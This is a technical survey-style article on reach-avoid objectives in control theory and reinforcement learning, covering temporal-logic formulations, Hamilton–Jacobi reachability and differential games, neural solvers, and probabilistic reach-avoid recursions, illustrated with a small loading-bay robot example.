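# Reach-avoid objectives in control theory and reinforcement learning

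## What a reach-avoid objective asks for

A reach-avoid objective requires a controlled system to reach a target set at some time without entering an unsafe set before then. For example, a drone may have to land on a pad without touching a building. Control theorists, who encountered the problem while studying pursuit games, find the starting points from which the task is possible by solving a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, try to find these starting points from data. Logicians write statements about time in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose basic operator "until" expresses almost exactly this task.

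### A loading bay with ten cells

For example, a delivery robot moves around a loading bay with a row of floor cells, A1 to A5, and a conveyor belt, B1 to B5, above it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belt (B)** | free | free | free | target | oil |
| **Floor (A)** | free | free | free | oil | free |

On the floor, the robot can move one cell left or right, step up onto the belt, or wait. On the belt, driving has no effect. The belt carries the robot one cell to the right at each step until B5, where the belt ends and the robot stays. The robot can drive through oil but is not supposed to.

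The robot's cell is its *state*, written x, which contains everything that affects what can happen next. Each move is an *action*, u. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on that the moves produce, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. One trajectory, the "ride", starts on the floor at A1, goes to A2, steps up to B2, then passes through B3 and B4 to B5, where it remains.

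Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the standard RL model, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward R(x, u), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come. The *value function* V(x) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from x. The *Bellman equation* gives the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors:

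V(x) = max over u of { R(x, u) + γ · expected V(next state) }.

A sum of rewards is an awkward way to state a reach-avoid objective. A robot might get 10 points for arriving at B4 and lose 5 for each step in oil, with the run ending on arrival and γ set to 0.9. From A5, waiting forever scores 0, while crossing the oil at A4 and going up to the target scores −5 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.81 = 3.6, so the policy with the highest value drives through the oil. A penalty above 9 would prevent this, but that threshold depends on the floor plan and γ, so someone would have to find it again for each new floor plan. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) start from the same objection in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, that cumulative reward is not suited to encoding temporal logic requirements.

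### The objective as an "until" formula

LTL builds formulas from propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state. Let g stand for "the robot is at the target" and a for "the robot is in oil". The logic has "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), as well as operators that refer to later steps of a trajectory.

| Formula | True of a trajectory when | On the ride, from A1 |
|---|---|---|
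| X g ("next") | g holds at the next step | false, the next cell is A2 |
| F g ("eventually") | g holds now or at some later step | true, at B4 |
| G ¬a ("always") | ¬a holds now and at every later step | false, because of B5 |
| ¬a U g ("until") | g holds at some step, and ¬a holds until then | true |

The formula ¬a U g is the reach-avoid objective. Replacing the propositions with numerical functions gives q U r, where r(x) ≥ 0 means that x is in the target and q(x) ≥ 0 means that x is safe. The functions r and q are called *margin functions*, and their magnitudes matter as well as their signs.

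Two details of "until" cause trouble. The first is whether the robot must ever reach the target. In LTL it must, because q U r is false if r never comes true. The weak until, W, drops this condition, so q W r holds if either q U r holds or q holds forever. A robot that waits on A1 forever therefore satisfies ¬a W g but not ¬a U g. Waiting satisfies the weak form from any safe cell where the robot can stay, even A5, from which it cannot safely reach the target, so a task that requires the parcel to be delivered needs the strong form. The identity q U r = F r ∧ (q W r) splits the strong form into a liveness part (something good happens eventually) and a safety part (nothing bad happens first).

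The other detail is whether safety must still hold at the moment of arrival, and papers differ on this. In the textbook semantics, q must hold at every step strictly before r does, so a robot could meet the objective by arriving at a target cell that has oil on it. Hsu and colleagues and *Back to the Future* (2021), which deals with reach-avoid games among several players, both include the arrival step in their safety conditions. *Reach-avoid Controllers Synthesis for Safety Critical Systems* (2023) requires safety only before the system first hits the target. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) includes the arrival step in its definition of U but leaves it out in several appendix proofs. The difference doesn't matter when the target and the unsafe set don't overlap, as in the loading bay and most applications. When they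 do overlap, the formula q U (q ∧ r) forces a safe arrival under either reading.

### Reach-avoid, reach-always-avoid, reach-and-stay

The ride satisfies ¬a U g, but it is a bad way to deliver a parcel because the robot is in oil one step after reaching the target and stays there. The reach-avoid objective places no condition on what happens after arrival, which is easy to forget because the name suggests otherwise.

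*Reach-always-avoid* is the stricter task of reaching the target and staying out of the unsafe set forever, written F r ∧ G q. The ride fails this task, as does every other trajectory in the loading bay, because whatever reaches B4 goes on to B5. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, illustrate the distinction with a simulated F-16 that has to fly into a given piece of airspace and must not crash afterwards.

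A medical example shows how much it can matter whether the system must stay safe after reaching the target. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, simulate a drug that enters the blood through a drip and leaves the body through the kidneys. The target is a therapeutic level of total exposure, meaning the concentration in the blood added up over time, and the unsafe set is any concentration in the kidneys above a toxic threshold. A controller computed for the reach-avoid task raises the concentration in the blood quickly and reaches the therapeutic level, but the concentration in the kidneys later exceeds the threshold. Stopping the drip as soon as the patient reaches the therapeutic level doesn't prevent this, because the drug already in the blood still has to pass through the kidneys. The controller for reach-always-avoid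 keeps the concentration in the kidneys below the threshold throughout and still achieves the exposure. The model is a simple one with continuous dosing, but the error comes from the choice of task, so a better solver for the reach-avoid problem would not fix it.

*Reach-and-stay*, written FG r, requires a system to get into the target and at some point remain there for good. Suppose B4 has a brake that lets a robot stop there. A robot that starts at A5, crosses the oil at A4, steps up to B4 and brakes then satisfies FG g, although it fails both of the tasks that mention oil. Conversely, a courier who delivers a parcel and walks safely home has met reach-always-avoid but not reach-and-stay. Many practical problems require both the safe approach and the staying. Gong, Li and Herbert (2025) point out in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* that the original Hamilton–Jacobi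 formulation does not guarantee safety after the system has reached its goal or the time horizon has run out. They instead look for the states from which a system can reach the target and then settle at a chosen point.

### Three ways to score the task

The simplest score for a starting state is yes or no, depending on whether some controller can meet the objective from there. The states that score yes form the *reach-avoid set*. In the loading bay without the brake, this set has seven states. From A1, A2 and A3, the robot can step onto the belt and ride to the target, and from B1, B2, B3 and B4, it doesn't need to do anything. The set excludes A4 and B5, which have oil on them, and A5, which has oil on both sides.

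A yes or no gives a learning program very little to go on, since nearly all early attempts end in the same "no". The *margin score* replaces it with a number for the whole trajectory:

score = max over t of min { r(x_t), min over s ≤ t of q(x_s) }.

The inner minimum is the worst safety margin up to time t. The value in braces is the smaller of this and the target margin at t, so a time t counts as a success only if the system is in the target then and has been safe all along. The outer maximum is the highest of these values over all times. Once the system enters the unsafe set, the inner minimum stays negative, so reaching the target later does not count as a success. Hsu and colleagues write the same objective with the signs reversed and minimise it.

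For the robot, let r be 0.5 minus the distance to B4, counted in cells along rows and columns, and let q be the distance to the nearest oil minus 0.5. The five moves of the ride give these values.

| Step t | Cell | r | q | Lowest q so far | Smaller of r and lowest q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| 1 | A2 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | B2 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
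| 3 | B3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | B4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | B5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The largest entry in the last column is 0.5, at step 4, so the ride meets the objective by half a cell. For reach-always-avoid, the score is the smaller of the best r and the worst q over the whole trajectory. Here that is min{0.5, −0.5} = −0.5, so the ride fails.

Scores for other formulas follow the same pattern. Sharpless, So and colleagues score "eventually" as a maximum over time and "always" as a minimum over time. They score "or" as the maximum of two scores and "and" as the minimum, and "not" changes the sign. This score is known as robustness. Some authors count a task as met only if the score is strictly above zero, while others accept zero. The half-cells in the example keep every score away from zero.

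The size of the number needs more careful interpretation than its sign. It depends on the units of r and q, which the formula compares directly, and in the drug example one measures exposure and the other a concentration. The size also doesn't reflect how long the task takes, so a robot that waits a thousand steps on A1 before setting off scores the same 0.5.

The value function for this score is the best score available from each state. In the loading bay it is 0.5 on the seven cells of the reach-avoid set and −0.5 on the other three, so its sign gives back the yes-or-no answer. It has a Bellman equation too, with maxima and minima where the usual one has a sum:

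V(x) = min { q(x), max { r(x), max over u of V(next state) } }.

A cell's value is the larger of its target margin and the best value among its successors, capped at its safety margin. This equation doesn't determine a unique value at A5, because waiting there makes the cell its own successor, and any value from −0.5 to 0.5 satisfies the equation. Adding a discount factor makes the solution unique.

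So far, each move has had only one possible outcome. Suppose now that the last stretch of belt is faulty, and one time in ten it throws the robot over B4 into the oil at B5. Control theorists often treat such a disturbance as an opponent. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines the value as the outcome of a game in which the controller raises the score and the disturbance lowers it, so a positive value means success even in the worst case. Here, the worst case is that the belt throws the robot into the oil every time, so the reach-avoid set shrinks to the single cell B4.

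The last way to score the task is by *probability*, meaning the chance, under the best policy, of reaching the target before entering the unsafe set. That chance is 1 from B4, 0.9 from each of the other six cells in the original set, and 0 from A4, A5 and B5. Turning it into a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) defines the reach-avoid set at level p as the starting states with a chance greater than p of success within a fixed time. In the loading bay, this set contains all seven cells at p = 0.8 and only B4 at p = 0.95. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) gives the example of a swimmer trying to reach an island in a river before going over a waterfall. If the swimmer is slower than the current, the chance of reaching the island is lower from a start downstream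 of it.

The probability and the margin score measure different things. You can't tell from a probability of 0.9 how close the successful runs came to the oil, or from a margin of half a cell how often the belt breaks down.

### Why "can reach" and "can stay safe" do not combine

A reach-avoid problem can't be solved by finding the states from which the system can reach the target, finding those from which it can stay safe forever, and taking the states in both sets. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why this method fails, one showing that it can wrongly include some states and the other that it can wrongly exclude others.

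The overlap can contain states from which the task is impossible. Sharpless, So and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to canoe across a river without hitting a rock. From the starting point, the canoeist can stay safe by never moving, or can cross by hitting a rock on the way, but no plan achieves both. Their example concerns reach-always-avoid, but it also applies to reach-avoid because the canoe hits the rock before it reaches the far bank. A5 in the loading bay is a state of the same kind. The best score there is 0.5 for reaching alone, by way of the oil at A4, and 0.5 for safety alone, by waiting, but the best score for the two together is −0.5. Solving the problems separately means finding the best plan for each and then combining the results, whereas the joint task scores every plan by the worse of its two margins before the best plan is chosen.

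The overlap can also leave out states from which the task is possible. A robot on B3 cannot stay out of the oil for ever, because the belt will take it to B5, but it will reach the target first, which is all the objective requires. Hsu and colleagues consider this case important for requirements that act as preconditions. Their example is an autonomous car that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a point from which any conflicting traffic could see it. The car may enter after reaching that point, so a test for permanent safety would rule out behaviour the designer wants.

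In the loading bay, the overlap consists of A1, A2, A3 and A5, while the reach-avoid set consists of A1, A2, A3 and the belt from B1 to B4. Neither contains the other, so the overlap is neither a cautious nor a generous estimate of the reach-avoid set. For reach-always-avoid, the overlap would be a generous estimate, because any state from which the system can reach the target and avoid failure forever must pass both separate tests. Solving the reach-avoid problem therefore requires both margins in the same calculation.

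### From one "until" to many

Most tasks have more than one stage. Suppose the robot has to visit column 2, on the floor or on the belt, and then go to A1, staying out of the oil until it has finished. If c means "in column 2" and h means "at A1", the formula is ¬a U (c ∧ (¬a U h)), which nests one reach-avoid objective inside another. From A1, the robot can reach column 2 by moving right to A2, or by stepping onto the belt and riding to B2. Both routes complete the first stage without touching oil, but the robot can't get back to A1 from B2. The first stage's target should therefore include only the cells in column 2 from which the robot can still finish the task. The task then becomes two ordinary reach-avoid problems, and solving the second gives the target for the first.

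Sharpless, So and colleagues prove that this works in general for nested "until" formulas, whose value functions are chains of reach-avoid value functions. Other formulas are harder to break down this way. For example, GF g, "visit the target again and again forever", has no last stage from which to work backwards. Staying safe up to a fixed time is not a reach-avoid task either in the finite-horizon setting of Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, who count it as a separate primitive. RL researchers now train agents on long temporal-logic formulas, using automata, special rewards and large neural networks to keep track of them. It is an open question how much of that work comes down to solving reach-avoid problems one after another. The answer matters in practice because the single reach-avoid problem is the part that control theorists have understood best and for longest.

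## Reach-avoid games and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, 1965 to 2015

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs worked from 1948 to 1954 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then served mainly the US Air Force. Researchers there were looking for the best way to steer a missile at an aircraft, but every scheme failed against some manoeuvre of the aircraft. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, Isaacs realised that they could not answer the question without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. He called such contests *differential games*, in which two players with opposite aims each control part of a system that moves according to differential equations. In an example from 1951, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty car park. Isaacs published his book *Differential Games* in 1965.

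In one of Isaacs's games, a reach-avoid problem, an attacker in the plane tries to reach a target area before a defender catches it. *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (2021) credits Isaacs with a geometric solution for players who have the same speed and can turn instantly. The points equally far from both players form a line, and the attacker can reach every point on its own side of that line first. If any part of the target lies on that side, the attacker wins by running straight to it. Otherwise the defender wins by running to the point on the line closest to the target. With the attacker at (0, 0) and the defender at (6, 0), the line is x = 3, so the attacker can reach a disc of radius 1 centred on (3.5, 0), but not one centred on (5, 0).

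The starting positions from which the attacker wins form the reach-avoid set, where the unsafe set is the set of states in which the attacker is caught. Isaacs used the term *game of kind* for the question of who wins and *game of degree* for the question of by how much. Geometry rarely answers either question once the players have different speeds or limited turning circles, and Isaacs's book contained many solved examples but no theorems guaranteeing that a solution exists. Part of the difficulty was specifying what each player knows about the other.

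### What each player may know

Suppose a cart moves along a line at velocity u · d. The controller picks u and an opponent picks d, and at every moment each must choose either +1 or −1. The controller wants to get the cart one metre to the right within two seconds. The winner depends on who sees the other's choice before choosing. If the controller does, it can match the sign of d and keep the cart moving right, but if the opponent does, it can pick the opposite sign to u and keep the cart moving left.

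Game theorists settle this by giving one player a *non-anticipative strategy*, which is a rule for replying to the other player's choices over time. If two sequences of choices agree up to some moment, the replies to them must also agree up to that moment. The player with this strategy can therefore use the other player's past and present choices but not future ones. The *lower value* of the game is the score under best play when the opponent has such a strategy, and the *upper value* is the score when the controller has one. If r is the cart's position minus 1, and the score is the highest r during the two seconds, the lower value from position 0 is −1 and the upper value is 1.

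The two values are equal under *Isaacs's condition*, which requires that the order in which the players choose does not affect the best rate at which the state can move in any given direction. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) notes that pursuit games satisfy this condition when each player steers a separate vehicle. The cart fails it because its velocity is a product of the two players' choices.

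When the values differ, the cautious choice is the lower one. Engineers model wind as if it could observe the pilot's control and react to it, although it can't. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that they do this because a guarantee has to cover every possible wind, including the one that happens to be worst for the control the pilot has chosen.

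### The reachable set as a contour line

A yes-or-no outcome has no slope, so calculus is of little use in analyzing it. The *level set* method therefore turns the game of kind into a game of degree by using a score whose sign gives the outcome, such as the margin score. The winning states are those where the value function V is at least zero, and the boundary of this set is where V is zero. A single function can describe a set of any shape this way, including one with holes or several pieces.

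Let the state move at velocity f(x, u, d), and suppose that only the score at a final time T counts. Over a short time δ, the value now must equal the best value the controller can secure a moment later:

V(x, t) = max over u of min over d of V(x + δ·f(x, u, d), t + δ).

For small δ, the value a moment later is roughly V + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f). Here ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed place, and the gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. Subtracting V from both sides and dividing by δ gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*:

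∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) = 0.

The second term is the *Hamiltonian*. The scores at time T are known, so a computer can start from them and work backwards.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, used this approach to find the states from which an opponent can force a collision. Scoring only the final time would miss two aircraft that collide and then separate before T. They therefore let the opponent freeze the motion, by multiplying f by any number from 0 to 1. An opponent who freezes the aircraft during a collision ensures that it still counts at the end. The equation becomes

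∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u of min over d of ∇V·f} = 0, with V = q at time T.

The added zero keeps V from rising as the calculation moves backwards in time. Mitchell and colleagues prove that the opponent can force a collision from exactly the states with V ≤ 0, where a margin of zero counts as a collision.

V often has kinks where it has no gradient, and at those points it can't satisfy the equation in the ordinary sense. Suppose a corridor is two metres long with an exit at each end, and a person walks at one metre per second. The time to the nearest exit rises from 0 at one end to 1 second in the middle and falls back to 0 at the other end. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the peak, so it satisfies the equation "the slope has size 1" everywhere else. But a zigzag that also drops to 0 in the middle satisfies the same equation away from its kinks, even though a person in the middle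 needs one second to reach an exit.

A *viscosity solution* must also meet a condition at the kinks. In the corridor, any smooth curve that touches the graph from below must have a slope of size at least 1 at that point, and any that touches from above must have a slope of size at most 1. The zigzag fails because a horizontal line, with slope 0, touches the bottom of its valley from below. The true answer passes because no smooth curve can touch its peak from below, and any that touches it from above has a slope between −1 and 1. Bernhard credits Crandall and Lions with this idea, and Evans and Souganidis with applying it to differential games. The condition made the solution unique and made it possible to show that several competing definitions of a game's value agree.

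In their main example, Mitchell and colleagues consider two aircraft at the same altitude, each with a fixed speed and a limited turning rate. One tries to come within a given distance of the other, which tries to stay away. Only their relative position and relative heading matter, so the state has three dimensions instead of six. When the aircraft are identical, the game has an exact solution. The team compared their computed boundary with about 240,000 exact boundary points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average error was below 3% of a cell.

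They then applied precomputed sets to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic centre in Oakland, California, where a conflict means two aircraft within five nautical miles of each other. The method detected all the potential conflicts and raised three false alarms. One detected conflict was between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and another from Anchorage to Los Angeles, which a controller had kept apart by ordering the first to descend. These results do not guarantee that the method classifies every state near the boundary correctly, because the numerical error can have either sign and a state just outside the computed set may be unsafe.

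### Adding something to avoid on the way

The aircraft example involves only one set, the collisions, whereas a reach-avoid problem has both a target set and an unsafe set. The value function V can then be discontinuous if it is defined in the obvious way, as the best target margin among the trajectories that never enter the unsafe set, or minus infinity if there are none. Suppose a strong current carries two boats without engines towards a jetty, past a wide rock. They start two centimetres apart, one just inside the line of the rock's edge and the other just outside it. The outer boat drifts past and reaches the jetty with a target margin of 5, but the inner one hits the rock, so V jumps from 5 to minus infinity within two centimetres. A grid method estimates slopes from the differences between neighbouring points, and differences taken across such a jump don't approximate a slope.

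Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, describe earlier attempts to get round this. Some used two coupled inequalities and others a single equation with a side condition, but their Hamiltonians were in general discontinuous, which again hampered numerical solution. Margellos and Lygeros put the constraint into the score instead. With the signs turned to match the convention used here, the score for being in the target at time T is

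min { r(x(T)), min over times τ from t to T of q(x(τ)) }.

The outer boat passes one centimetre from the rock and scores 0.01, while the inner boat cuts one centimetre into it and scores −0.01. The sign still separates success from failure, but the score changes gradually. Margellos and Lygeros prove that shifting the start by a small distance changes the value by at most a constant times that distance, so the value function V is continuous. However, the size of V no longer measures how far into the target the best safe trajectory gets; for the outer boat, it measures the clearance from the rock.

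The value function is the unique viscosity solution of

min { q − V, ∂V/∂t + min over d of max over u of ∇V·f } = 0, with V = min{r, q} at time T.

The minimum over d comes first because Margellos and Lygeros give the controller the non-anticipative strategy, which lets it react to the current wind. Under Isaacs's condition the order makes no difference. For a target that the system may reach at any time up to T, they also use the freezing trick, but here the controller stops the system on arrival and waits. This replaces the Hamiltonian with the larger of itself and zero.

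Their case study concerns two Airbus A320s whose flight plans cross, in winds of up to 12 metres per second. Each must pass through a "target window", a region of airspace with an opening and a closing time, while keeping clear of the other aircraft. The calculation runs backwards in time. It first finds the states at the opening time from which an aircraft can get through the window before it closes, then the earlier states from which it can reach that set without a conflict. Each aircraft has two coordinates, its distance along the route and its altitude. Running the calculations for the two aircraft in parallel avoids a joint problem in four dimensions. The resulting set excludes the conflict zone and some states that would lead into it. It guarantees only that some combination of controls for the two aircraft works, so the pilots would have to coordinate.

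The journal version appeared in 2011, and a correction followed in 2019. *Remarks and Errata* repairs a step in the proof that V solves the equation and adds an assumption to the proof that the sign of V gives the reach-avoid set. The assumption is that, for each choice by the opponent, the velocities available to the controller form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two available velocities is also available. Without it, V can indicate success when no control succeeds. For example, a robot that must stay exactly on a line, but can drive only at +1 or −1 and never stand still, can keep its deviation as small as it likes by switching direction fast enough. V is therefore 0, which counts as success, even though no control keeps the robot on the line.

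The correction also covers controllers that see the state but not the opponent's current move. Consider a point on a line that starts at 0. The defender must keep it between −1 and 1 and can push with a strength of up to 1, while the opponent can push with a strength of up to 1 plus the point's distance from 0. The two are equally strong at 0, so a defender who sees the opponent's push can cancel it forever. If the defender sees only the position, the opponent can push in the same direction as the defender, which moves the point off 0, and from then on the opponent is stronger. The value function still counts 0 as a win for the defender. *Remarks and Errata* notes that such points usually take up no volume, so they rarely matter in a computation.

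### Targets and obstacles that move

The freezing trick fails when the target moves, because a vehicle that freezes on arrival stays still while the target moves on. The older remedy was to treat time as another coordinate of the state, which turns a moving target into a fixed shape in a space with one more dimension. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014; conference paper, 2015) gives an equation that doesn't need the extra dimension.

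It follows from the Bellman equation for the loading bay. With an opponent, a short time step δ, and margins r and q that may depend on time, that equation reads

V(x, t) = min { q, max { r, max over u of min over d of V(next state, t + δ) } }.

As before, the value at the next state is roughly V + δA, where A stands for ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f. Subtracting V from every term leaves

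0 = min { q − V, max { r − V, δA } }.

Whether the right-hand side is zero depends only on the signs of the three terms, and multiplying A by a positive δ doesn't change its sign. So δ can go, and the result is

min { q − V, max { r − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f } } = 0,

with V = min{r, q} at the final time, when the system must be in the target and safe at once. Mathematicians call this a *double-obstacle variational inequality*. An "obstacle" here is a function that V may not cross, and V has a ceiling at q and a floor at min{r, q}. Fisac and colleagues prove that the value function is its unique viscosity solution.

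At least one of the three terms must be zero at every state, and the loading bay has a cell for each case.

| Term equal to zero | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q − V | The present danger limits the score, whatever happens later | A4: the robot can step up to B4, worth 0.5, but the oil caps the value at −0.5 |
| r − V | Now is the best time to count as arrived | B4: r is 0.5, and the belt goes on to B5, worth −0.5 |
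| ∂V/∂t + max min ∇V·f | The score depends on what comes later | A1: the value 0.5 comes from A2 |

The computation follows the same pattern. At each step backwards in time, it

1. updates V with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation,
2. raises V to r wherever V is lower, and
3. lowers V to q wherever V is higher.

The last line is the only extra work compared with a fixed target, apart from looking up r and q afresh at each time.

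Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A vehicle with a top speed of 0.5 has 0.5 units of time to reach a square target that moves down the plane at speed 1.5. A smaller square obstacle, 0.2 wide, moves down at speed 1. Because the obstacle is faster than the vehicle, there is a triangular region ahead of it, about 0.17 long, from which the vehicle can't get out of the way in time. The computation classified the states in this region as losing. On grids from 51 × 51 to 301 × 301 points, the computed boundary was off by about a tenth of the grid spacing on average and about half the spacing at most.

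The other example has an opponent. An attacker with speed 2 moves in a square towards a target that travels upwards at 1.5. A defender with speed 3 can move only along a vertical line and wins by coming within 0.1 of the attacker. An obstacle grows downwards and closes the passage beneath it. If the defender starts near the bottom, the attacker can't get through that passage from the left but can go over the top. If the defender starts near the top, the attacker can get through underneath only if it starts close enough to arrive before the passage closes or the target moves too far away.

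This game has three coordinates, or four with time added to the state. The four-dimensional calculation took about 1 hour and 50 minutes on a laptop, with 45 points per dimension. The new method took about 3 minutes with 51 points per dimension, and the two boundaries agreed to within a grid cell. Fisac and colleagues call this a speedup of two orders of magnitude, but their reported times differ by a factor of about 37. Most of the speedup comes from the smaller grid, which has 133,000 points instead of 4.1 million.

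### The cost of a grid

The same arithmetic limits every method that stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension and 8 bytes per value, storing V for a single time step takes the following amounts of memory.

| Dimensions | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 4 | 100 million | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |

Using relative coordinates for the two aircraft reduces the grid from a trillion points to a million. Larger grids take more time as well as more memory. Mitchell and colleagues point out that halving the grid spacing in three dimensions makes the calculation at least eight times as long. They could work interactively with up to three dimensions and found four or five slow but feasible. Bernhard put the practical limit at three or four. He also noted that players' best moves usually depend on the gradient of V, which is harder to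 approximate well than V itself.

In a few systems, the equations of motion split cleanly into smaller groups, so a program can solve each group on its own grid and combine the results. Bansal and colleagues report using this method to compute exact reachable sets for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

Neural networks avoid the grid. In *DeepReach* (2020), Bansal and Tomlin represent V by a network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training draws random states and times, computes the network's derivatives there, and adjusts its weights until the left-hand side of the equation is close to zero. Memory use then depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes one later version that also trains on values from a planner that looks a short time ahead.

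By late 2026, such solvers had reached problems with tens of dimensions. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, handle systems where no formula gives the best moves, so a separate optimisation has to find them at every sampled point. They show that training can treat these moves as constants, which avoids differentiating through the optimisation. Their experiments range from 2 to 50 dimensions and use the inequality of Fisac and colleagues for the reach-avoid cases. In a two-dimensional pursuit game, the volume of the computed set differed from a grid solution by 0.11%. The larger problems cannot be solved on a grid, so for a version of the game with many independent pairs of players, they compared the network's predictions with simulated runs.

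A small error in volume can hide a serious error at the boundary, where a safety controller has to act. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Contract2Reach*, 2026) measured the boundary directly and found errors that volume comparisons had missed. They also found that DeepReach-type solvers are sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Their method divides the time horizon into slices and fits a network to each in turn, starting from the last. It was less sensitive to the learning rate and recovered boundaries more accurately in tests that included a 13-dimensional quadrotor and a 40-dimensional network system.

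*ConDR* (2026) attributes one weakness of DeepReach to its training objective, which penalises deviations from the equation equally in both directions. A network can therefore score well in training and still label some unsafe states as safe. Grid solutions can also err in either direction, but refining the grid brings them closer to the true boundary at a measurable rate. Training a network for longer does not guarantee a similar improvement. Neural solvers of this kind still need the velocity function f, which an RL agent usually does not have.

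## Reaching safely as a probability, from 2008

In the Hamilton–Jacobi approach, the controller is designed for the worst possible gust, as if the wind were an opponent. If gust strength follows a bell curve, a stronger gust is always possible, so no controller can guarantee a safe landing, even if the aircraft would land safely on 999 days out of 1,000. When disturbances are random, the probability of success under the best policy is a more useful measure. Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros, in *On a Problem of Stochastic Reach-Avoid Set Characterization* (2011), point out that even requiring success with probability one can be too strict, since safety assessments commonly limit the probability of an accident. They look for a policy that reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

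### The recursion

Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014), in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem*, trace the standard solution for systems that move in steps to Abate and colleagues (2008) and to Summers and Lygeros (2010). It treats the probability of success as the average of a payoff that is 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, write the payoff over T steps as

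sum over j from 0 to T of { [x_j is in the target] × product over i < j of [x_i is safe and not in the target] },

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Only the first safe arrival contributes to the sum, so the payoff never exceeds 1.

Let Vₙ(x) be the best chance of success from x with n steps left. V₀ is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, and for n ≥ 1

- Vₙ(x) = 1 if x is in the target,
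- Vₙ(x) = 0 if x is unsafe,
- Vₙ(x) = max over u of expected Vₙ₋₁(next state) otherwise.

Suppose a robot has to get from a yard to a dock without falling into a ditch. From the yard it can take a shortcut, which leads to the dock with probability 0.6 and into the ditch with probability 0.4, or it can drive without risk to the foot of a ramp. Climbing the ramp takes it to the dock with probability 0.8, into the ditch with probability 0.1, and back to the yard with probability 0.1.

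| Steps left | Ramp | Yard, by shortcut | Yard, by ramp | Yard, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With one step left, the robot should take the shortcut, because if it headed for the ramp it would get no further than the foot. With two or more steps left, the ramp is better. The best policy therefore depends on the time remaining as well as the state.

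In continuous time, the noise adds second derivatives to the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. If σ is the matrix that describes the strength of the noise in each direction, the equation becomes

∂V/∂t + max over u of { ∇V·f + ½ trace(σσᵀ∇²V) } = 0,

with V = 1 in the target and V = 0 in the unsafe set. The new term appears because noise spreads the next state over a small neighbourhood, and where V curves upwards, its average over that neighbourhood is higher than its value in the middle. The payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the target, so Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a version of viscosity solutions that allows jumps. They also assume that the noise acts in every direction.

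### Without a time limit

Suppose the robot has unlimited time and may also wait in the yard. Dropping the step count from the recursion gives two equations:

V(ramp) = 0.8 + 0.1 · V(yard),
V(yard) = max { 0.6, V(ramp), V(yard) }.

The last entry in the second equation stands for waiting, which allows the equations to have many solutions, as it did at A5 in the loading bay. For example, V(yard) = 1 and V(ramp) = 0.9 satisfy both equations, although no policy delivers the parcel with certainty. Any other value of V(yard) from 8/9 to 1 also gives a solution.

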